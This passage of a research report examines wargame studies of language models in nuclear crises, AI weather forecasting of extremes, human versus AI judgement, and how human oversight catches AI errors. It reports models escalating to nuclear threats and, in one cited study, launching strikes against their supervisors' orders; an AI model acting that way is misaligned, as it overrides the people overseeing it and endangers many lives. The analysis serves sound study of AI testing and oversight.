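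| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini was the only model to choose an all-out nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the accident rule raised its chosen actions from 725 and 950. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

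Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the player with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, while Claude's stayed at about 850. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

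The deadline may be only part of the explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause.

### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

Press accounts disagree about what Payne's best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. The headline of *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to threats and alerts. *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

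Payne's paper contains both figures, and they are compatible. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and one side did in the remaining game. Payne separately reports "tactical nuclear use", defined as an action of 450 or higher, in 95 per cent of games. This is above the figure for any single model because a game counts if even one player takes such an action.

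The label for the second count is slightly misleading, because every action from 450 upwards counts as use, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. A player could therefore move from conventional war straight to a threat against cities and be counted without firing a nuclear weapon. Axios repeated the paper's wording, but players may have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

Axios also reported that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. After actions of 450 or higher, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix.

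Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show how people would have played. The newsletter Import AI (2026) wrongly reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But the game awards territory to whoever escalates further and gives no credit for avoiding a war, and real leaders have never faced such rules. People who wanted to win this game might have escalated too, and only running it with people would show how often.

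### The models or the rules of the game

Earlier studies also found that language models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models control of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions. All the models escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

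Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put both national security experts and language models through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the result as the models being significantly more aggressive than the experts. The original wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is more cautious: the models "can be more aggressive" and respond strongly to changes in the scenario. Even this comparison is limited because experts in an exercise know that nobody will die.

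League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory obtained a different result. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, let AI players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and gave them no goals. The players avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

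The escalation has at least two possible explanations. Panda and Reddie suspect it comes from the training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training data. League and Dawson suspect it comes from the goals that the game sets. Their evidence is thin, with only a few runs of each of three cases. They also changed both the goals and the format of the moves from Payne's games, so they cannot tell which made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying one factor at a time.

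That experiment would cost little to run, and its result matters to anyone who wants to use these games as safety tests. If the escalation comes from the training texts, a model might also escalate in a real crisis. If it comes from the game's objective, the results reflect the game more than the model. However, a government that told its AI adviser to win would be setting much the same objective.

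Running a simulation more times does not remove a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Testers can vary the model, the instructions and the language to find out how much the answers depend on each. Language is an obvious one to vary, since all of Payne's games were in English.

Replaying real crises is another possible check, but the models' training data includes accounts of them. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the board. A model that correctly resolves a simulated Cuban missile crisis may likewise be repeating what Kennedy did, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a crisis absent from its training data.

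### A test with known answers

Weather forecasting provides a better test of whether learned systems can handle events absent from their training data, because researchers can check forecasts against the actual weather within days. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet with and without data on the strongest tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5), then tested them on Category 5 storms.

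The version trained without strong storms forecast global weather about as well as the version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. This failure therefore did not show up in its average score. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model had some skill with Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

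A second study, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), seemed to confirm the weakness. It compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Rare behaviour can also cause errors, even when the event is not especially strong. Pangu-Weather, one of the three AI models, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on typhoons that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

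Other researchers then argued that the comparison of records was unfair. The three AI models each produced a single forecast, and they were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts 38°C on a hundred similar days, and the actual temperatures range from 34°C to 42°C but average 38°C. If we look only at the days that reached 42°C, the forecast is four degrees too low, even though the model estimated the average perfectly. A physics-based model run once does not smooth its forecast in this way.

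Newer AI systems produce a range of possible outcomes, so researchers can compare them with a physics-based *ensemble*, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems on the weather of 2022. The scores penalised both missed records and false alarms, so a system could not do well by always predicting extremes. The AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin by which the record was broken. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

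Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached a similar conclusion with two AI systems. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI systems. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so much of the gap came from a bias that forecasters know how to correct. But the AI systems still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

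The evidence on storms is also encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near the cyclones than worldwide.

These results refute the general claim that AI forecasts fail once the weather goes beyond local records. They do not overturn Sun and Hassanzadeh's result, because nobody removed the strongest events from the training data of the newer systems. A record in London may also resemble an ordinary hot day in Madrid, so a system can forecast a record in one place by using what it has learned from another. Both studies of heat records cover only one year.

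The meteorologists could settle much of their disagreement by finding a better way to score the forecasts against what actually happened, although Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of some models reversed when they switched between two standard reconstructions of the same weather. An AI adviser on nuclear crises might transfer what it had learned from conventional crises, as FourCastNet transferred some skill between oceans. But unlike with the weather forecasts, nobody could check whether it had until a nuclear crisis occurred.

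### What simulated crises can establish

Simulated crises are most useful for finding failures. A tester can show that a system can fail with one plausible scenario, without knowing how often that scenario occurs. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines in Payne's games, which is a good reason to test any proposed AI adviser with and without deadlines, even if the games resemble no real crisis. Some failures will be caused by the simulation itself, but developers can investigate them before anyone relies on the system.

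Simulations also let testers compare systems under identical conditions, but testers need to repeat the comparison under different ones. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three played with a deadline, so a buyer who tested under only one condition would have been misled about the other.

Simulations can also train people. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models could write scenarios, help human players anticipate an adversary's responses, and search the notes afterwards for moments when players' actions did not match their stated reasons. Officers could practise checking a warning against direct sensor data, as they had to do in June 1980. Training does not require the model to predict a real government's behaviour correctly, although an exercise with a very unrealistic opponent could teach the wrong lesson.

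What simulation cannot provide is a failure rate for real crisis decisions. Suppose an AI adviser handles 30,000 simulated crises without a failure, which supports a bound of 1 in 10,000 inside the simulator. Suppose also that assessors see a 5 per cent chance that the simulated opponents are so unrealistic that the adviser would fail in one real crisis in ten. The probability of failure in the next real crisis could then be as high as

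0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/10 ≈ 1/200

Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the simulator, so another million runs would barely change it. The 5 per cent figure is a guess. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with mathematically optimal strategies, historical cases and human players, but accept that none would fully make up for the lack of data from a nuclear war.

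## Whether human judgement is any better tested

Simulated crises cannot show how often an AI adviser would fail in real ones, but nobody has measured how often presidents and finance ministers fail in them either. Excluding AI from crisis decisions for lack of evidence may therefore hold it to a higher standard than the people it would replace.

### The human-baseline objection

No leader has had to decide how to respond to an incoming nuclear attack. With a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, a finance minister who serves for five years has about an 11 per cent chance of facing one, so any minister who does is probably facing their first. Leaders can take part in exercises, but these have the same gaps whether they test a minister or an AI system.

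In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion with two former US officials, host Jordan Schneider objects that human control of the final decision is little comfort if the human is a stressed president with five minutes to pick a war plan. He says he would choose a Waymo over an average human driver every time, and he expects AI to do much intelligence work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years.

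The record of human judgement in nuclear alarms is thin. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov's alarm in 1983 make five serious false alarms, none of which led to a launch. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45 per cent. Including other Cold War alarms would lower that figure, but false alarms cannot show how people would handle a real attack. The record is also biased towards success, because a nuclear war might have left few people to record the failure.

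Keeping AI out of these decisions also carries risks. Suppose officials mishandle 20 per cent of financial crises, an AI system would mishandle 5 per cent, and nobody has measured either rate. Excluding the system would then lead to four times as many mishandled crises as using it, without anyone being aware of the difference.

Schneider's comparison with Waymo supports his case less than it appears to. Waymo's cars have beaten a measured human crash rate, but there is no measured error rate for presidents in nuclear crises, nor any record of how AI performs in them.

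### When experience produces good judgement

Even without a failure rate, there may be grounds for trusting experienced people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when those grounds exist. They came to the question with opposite experiences of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's statistics showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

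They expected to disagree, but they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions.

1. The environment is regular enough. There must be stable relationships between cues that people can pick up and what happens next.
2. People have had prolonged practice in that environment, with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Both conditions, reliable cues and the chance to learn them, follow from treating intuition as recognition. A nurse in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing an infection before the blood test turns positive, because she has cared for many babies and soon found out which ones were infected. A stock picker gets plenty of practice but fails the first condition, since a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Experienced firefighters fail the second in a burning skyscraper whose structural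 supports have lost their heat shielding, because they have never faced such a fire. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decision making only under identifiable conditions.

A person's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the conditions. Kahneman and Klein point out that people cannot tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a rough mental shortcut.

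The psychologist Robin Hogarth similarly distinguished *kind* learning environments, where people learn the right lessons from experience, from *wicked* ones, where they learn the wrong ones. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The doctor's forecasts always came true because he was spreading the infection between patients on his hands, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

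*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. More practice can average out noise, but it may not help with a systematic difference. When the learner is a neural network, engineers call such a difference distribution shift.

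### Why crises teach people badly

Hogarth and colleagues illustrate the mismatches with a manager who uses a test to hire staff. Each of the three mismatches in this table has an equivalent in crises.

| Mismatch | The hiring manager | Crisis decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | Never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Warning officers see false alarms but no attacks |
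| The cases have changed | Does not notice that the strongest graduates have stopped applying | An opponent has new leaders or new missiles |
| The decision affects the result | Gives the chosen applicants good mentors, so the test looks better than it is | A regulator acts on a warning, and no crisis follows |

The missing cases matter most in nuclear warning. An officer who dismissed every alarm as false would have had a perfect record so far.

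Operators can also lack experience of a fault in their own equipment. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, by the engineer Marc Brooker (2019), applies Hogarth's idea to the Chernobyl reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in charge on the night of the accident, later asked how the operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the design, but Brooker's point does not depend on his account. Operators can apply their experience flawlessly and still be wrong about a danger it never included.

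Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, largely because Philip Tetlock's research found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But they put warfare in the same category as poker, where outcomes are uncertain but skilled players still do better. A nuclear crisis may therefore contain useful cues, though leaders fail the second condition because they have had no chance to learn them. An official who has worked on a dozen banking crises in different countries has more practice but still gets poor feedback, since nobody sees what a different rescue would have done.

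Skill in one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill in another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether experience produced expertise. The review concluded that it did for photo interpreters but not for intelligence analysts. Recognising a missile launcher in a picture seems much easier to learn than working out what its owner intends, for people as well as machines.

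Kahneman and Klein report a review that strengthens this objection. It covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. When cues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it weighs them the same way every time, while people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. If crises offer only weak cues, we would expect people to do worst in them.

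However, Kahneman and Klein also say that building and using a formula requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. The studies in the review could compare predictions with known outcomes, such as whether a patient had a throat infection, but crisis decisions meet none of the three requirements. A language model can give advice without having seen a body of similar crises, but testers still need similar cases to find out whether the advice is good.

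### Whether people handle novelty better

One reply to the objection is that people bring broad experience to situations they have never faced. Petrov, for example, judged his alarm correctly without having seen a nuclear attack. Kahneman and Klein say that recognising when a case fits no familiar pattern is a mark of real expertise.

The claim that people handle novel situations better than AI is empirical. Scharre put it strongly in a January 2025 debate reported by Breaking Defense: "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." The same article noted that the lack of past nuclear wars is a problem for human analysts too.

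The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests the general claim quite directly. It consists of small visual games on a grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out by playing what the objects do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games, while the best of the leading AI systems scored 0.50 per cent in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

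The scoring formula in *Schema* (2026) gives later levels more weight and penalises wasted moves by the square of the excess, so these scores are not success rates. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first three in as many moves as a typical human scores 40 per cent. If it needs twice as many moves, it scores 10 per cent. An agent with a very low score may therefore still have some ability to learn the game.

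The format may also have held the early systems back. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for humans, although the medians were nearly the same. The evidence is weak because there were only five games and the translation into text was inexact, but it suggests that part of the difficulty lay in reading the grid.

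Even so, the September results are hard to reconcile with Scharre's general claim. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent, and at its maximum reasoning setting it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median for members of the public who completed the level, so the comparison is with ordinary players rather than the best ones. But Scharre's claim was about humans in general, and by this measure Astra adapts to unfamiliar games at least as well as most people do.

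The results provide much less evidence about reliability in a crisis. ARC Prize notes the games' narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals. A move that works once will work again in the same position, and no opponent is trying to mislead the player. Players can also learn from harmless mistakes, whereas a president can't safely launch a small attack to learn its effects.

The number of games is another limit. ARC Prize ran Astra on 55 unpublished games. Even if Astra completed all 55, its failure rate on new games of the same kind could still be up to about 5 per cent. The score also depends heavily on the test settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI adviser could therefore perform very differently in use if the buyer tested it with other settings.

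Forecasts of political events would be a closer test, because they concern real governments and testers can eventually check the answers. A tester could ask an AI system and a group of experts several hundred questions, such as whether a government will impose sanctions by a certain date, and score their answers. The human standard is higher than Tetlock's first results suggest, since his later tournaments found some people who were consistently good at forecasting about a year ahead.

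A good score would show that an AI system can interpret political news but would not validate its estimates for the rarest events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. Fifty years without an attack would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. That difference in estimates could matter a great deal to a leader assessing a missile warning.

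### Several people, or several copies of one model

Another reply is that people rarely decide alone and can correct each other, as officers at different command posts did in June 1980. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that nuclear states have built systems so that safety no longer depends on one person refusing to turn a key.

This reply is also empirical, and it is stronger the more independent the people are. If five officers each misjudge 10 per cent of alarms and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But officers share training, superiors and often the same screen, so their errors may not be independent. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.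 Kahneman and Klein add that organisations tend to suppress doubts gradually as they commit to a plan. In the American system, the president alone makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so colleagues can correct the information behind the decision more easily than the decision itself.

Copies of one AI model have a more serious version of this problem, because the consistency that helps formulas outperform people also leads the copies to make the same mistakes. If every command post used the same model, a weakness in it would affect them all, which is a common-cause failure. A language model's answers do vary, and a vote among copies can remove some of that random error. But suppose a model misjudges 10 per cent of alarms, including 8 per cent that every copy misjudges in the same way. The vote would then be wrong on at least 8 per cent of alarms, however many copies took part.

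Models from different developers would probably share fewer errors, though their training data overlaps. Testers could measure how often the models fail on the same simulated alarms, but the result might not hold in a real crisis.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) raises the possibility that rival states will rely on similar AI systems, as if they had hired the same adviser. If those systems tend to interpret large military exercises as preparation for war, both states might go on alert at once, and each would see the other's alert as confirming its fear. Human advisers can share a doctrine too, but rival governments would find it hard to employ the same person.

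### Errors that are harder to foresee

Stadelmann and colleagues also argue that AI systems make different errors from people, and that these errors look nonsensical to the people who have to catch them. In their example, a language model gets a question that describes a surgeon as a boy's father, but it answers that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The model had seen many versions of an old riddle in which "the mother" is the right answer, and it followed that pattern instead of the question's wording.

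They describe a military equivalent that is harder to notice. A system trained to flag sharp departures from normal activity might miss a slow change in troop movements that would worry an experienced analyst. The analyst would get no warning and might take that as reassurance.

If machine errors are harder to foresee, they will also be harder to guard against. Armed forces have long experience with tired, frightened and overconfident officers and have designed procedures with those failings in mind, but they have much less experience with AI advisers.

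But Stadelmann and colleagues argue for this difference without measuring it. The military cases are hypothetical, and the riddle is one wrong answer from one model. They also say that the errors are predictable to someone who understands how the models work, so training people might remove part of the difficulty. Their warning that a model reports its results confidently whether or not they are right also applies to people, since Kahneman and Klein found something similar about human intuition.

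As a remedy, they propose training people and AI systems together, so that each team learns where its system tends to fail. This seems sensible for tasks where trainers know the right answer. For a nuclear crisis, the team would have to train against simulated opponents, and it could learn to predict errors that occur only in the simulator.

### Responsibility

The last reply is mainly moral. A bank rescue can cost taxpayers billions, and they can hold a finance minister responsible in a way they cannot hold a computer. Parliament can question the minister, a court can review the decision, and voters can remove the government. None of this might be possible after a nuclear war, so the argument about nuclear weapons has to rest on who has the authority to decide. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that using nuclear weapons is an inherently political decision, and that the American system was designed to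 leave it to the president's own assessment.

Vaddi's argument is partly empirical, since he also doubts that present systems can judge political consequences well enough. Schneider agreed that a computer might predict with 97 per cent certainty that a strike would kill a country's leader and still be unable to predict who would take over. Tetlock's results suggest that human experts would struggle with that question too.

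Responsibility might also affect how well people decide. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence partly because their mistakes put them at direct personal risk. But fear of blame can also make decisions worse, for example if it leads a minister to delay an unpopular rescue until the banks can no longer be saved.

The moral argument would still apply if tests proved an AI system more accurate, and it is not evidence that people are more accurate now. Someone who accepts it has to decide how many extra failures to tolerate for the sake of accountability. If officials mishandled 20 per cent of crises and an AI system only 5 per cent, some people would still want an elected minister to decide and others would not, and better testing could not settle the disagreement.

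### Choosing between two unmeasured judges

The objection shows that human judgement in crises has not been proven reliable, so a government that keeps people in charge on the grounds that they are reliable lacks the evidence to support that reason.

But the lack of evidence about people is not evidence for AI. Five false alarms are consistent with a human failure rate as high as 45 per cent, and the AI system's rate is also unknown, so either could be the better judge. Some proposed rules would ask only that AI do as well as people, but a tester would need to know both rates to check that.

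Governments still have to choose, and they can compare the likely consequences of each choice. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk discussion, argues that leaving the first decision to use nuclear weapons with the president has little downside beyond "a very stressful few minutes", while automating it would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it does not require presidents to be reliable. It applies only to that decision. McGuire thinks AI will be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection, where testers can give people and machines the same recorded launches and count the errors each makes.

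## When human oversight prevents errors and when it does not

A government can have a person check an AI system's work instead of relying on either alone. *Human oversight* is any arrangement in which someone can understand, question, stop or reverse what an AI system does. If that person reliably catches the system's errors, the two together could be safe enough even if nobody has proved much about the system alone. In published experiments, though, people have caught anywhere from nearly all of the errors to fewer than one in five.

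### Forms of oversight and what they need

A person can oversee an AI system before, during or after it acts. Under *approval*, nothing happens until the person agrees, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and decides whether to treat the patient. Under *supervision*, the system acts while the person watches and can stop it, as an airline crew does with an autopilot. Under *review*, the person examines decisions that have already taken effect, as an auditor does with a sample of loans.

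Requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect offers the best chance of preventing harm, but it slows the system to that person's pace. When a person supervises the system instead, an error takes effect unless they notice it in time. Reviewing decisions afterwards can only prevent the same error from happening again, so it suits a bank making thousands of small loans but not a military deciding whether to launch missiles.

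All three depend on the same conditions, although a reviewer who works afterwards needs them less urgently.

1. *Time.* The person can finish a real check before the harm occurs.
2. *Independent information.* The person has evidence that did not come through the AI system.
3. *Competence.* The person knows the task well enough to recognise a wrong answer.
4. *Authority to refuse.* The person may say no, and doing so will not end their career.
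5. *A safe alternative.* Something acceptable happens if the person says no.

An engineer who reviews an AI system's chip layout has all five, but an officer who receives a missile warning has only a few minutes and no safe alternative.

Armed forces often adopt AI to act faster, which leaves less time for checking. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of an AI command system called Maven. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, though planners may have vetted many of them before the war. Keating also cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the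 time. The Israeli army has disputed accounts of how it used the system. If the report is right, people often formally approved strikes without really checking them.

### How many errors get through

For an AI error to cause harm under oversight, the system has to make it and the person has to miss it:

combined failure rate = AI's error rate × chance that the person misses the error, given that the AI made it

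Suppose an AI system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of its errors. The reviewer then misses an error in one case in 10,000. If the reviewer comes to trust the system and catches only 30 per cent of its errors, the rate of missed errors rises to 7 cases in 10,000.

Growing trust can cancel an improvement in the AI. If developers make the system five times as accurate, so that it is wrong once in 5,000 cases, but people trust it more and catch only 30 per cent of its errors instead of 90, then 1.4 cases in 10,000 end in an error, 40 per cent more than before.

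The words "given that the AI made it" matter because some cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer. A reviewer who judges 90 per cent of all X-rays correctly may catch only half of the AI's mistakes if the same blurred images mislead both. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's overall error rate would then give one-fifth of the pair's true error rate.

Reviewers can also add errors by overruling correct outputs. If an AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them misses 1. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules one in 1,000 correct outputs, that adds about 10 errors, so the AI and reviewer together make about 11, more than the AI alone. The harm from these added errors depends on the decision. Rejecting a good chip layout wastes a few hours of computing, but dismissing a true warning of an attack could deprive a country of its chance to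 respond.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

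People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, so a typical human-AI pair would outperform roughly three-quarters of people working alone. But the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works best on tasks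 that people already do well without the AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree, and they draw on largely separate sets of experiments. Both average over tasks that mostly have nothing to do with safety, and a gain in average performance can hide an increase in the most dangerous errors.

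Medicine has the most detailed evidence on when human oversight prevents errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions.

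The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong before seeing CORA's answer | 27% | 48% |
| Physician wrong afterwards | 10% | 66% |

CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions. Physicians with CORA did worse than that, but better than physicians alone. Their errors and CORA's were not independent, since the physicians found the questions CORA got wrong much harder. When CORA was wrong, they ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time, close to the 30 per cent catch rate in the example above.

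Citations made a large difference. Among physicians who had been right when CORA was wrong, 23 of the 25 who thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own. Of the 23 who thought at least one citation did, only 8 kept theirs. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer persuasive. Still, wrong answers seem especially hard to catch when they come with a plausible source.

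*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag. Dratsch and colleagues studied errors of commission by giving 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. Experience reduced these errors but did not prevent them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

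*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. What people say they would do is therefore poor evidence that they will catch an error.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted wrong AI advice with harmful results in only 0.2 per cent of observations. Harm was rare in that trial, which is what matters to patients. But the figure does not measure how well the pathologists caught errors, because it is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 1 per cent of observations, they adopted a fifth of its errors with harmful results, but if it was wrong in 10 per cent, they adopted only a fiftieth.

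Having the AI explain its advice is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. In a randomised study that Stein describes, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations to the biased advice reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and that difference could be due to chance. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that provided them. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that the results may differ because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, and can increase it otherwise. A citation that a doctor can read in a minute might therefore help, while a long account of an opponent's supposed intentions might persuade people without helping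 them check it.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Some over-reliance remains, since the physicians who used CORA had all answered first and still relied on it too much. Answering first also doesn't necessarily make a person working with the AI better than the AI alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that neither arrangement proved better than the AI alone.

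Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be more promising than having the person repeat the AI's judgement. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when each handled separate parts of the task, but this finding is exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, but a person may oversee the same system for years. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why oversight may get worse over that time. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. The skills they need to take over also fade without practice, and they have to use those skills when something unusual has gone wrong.

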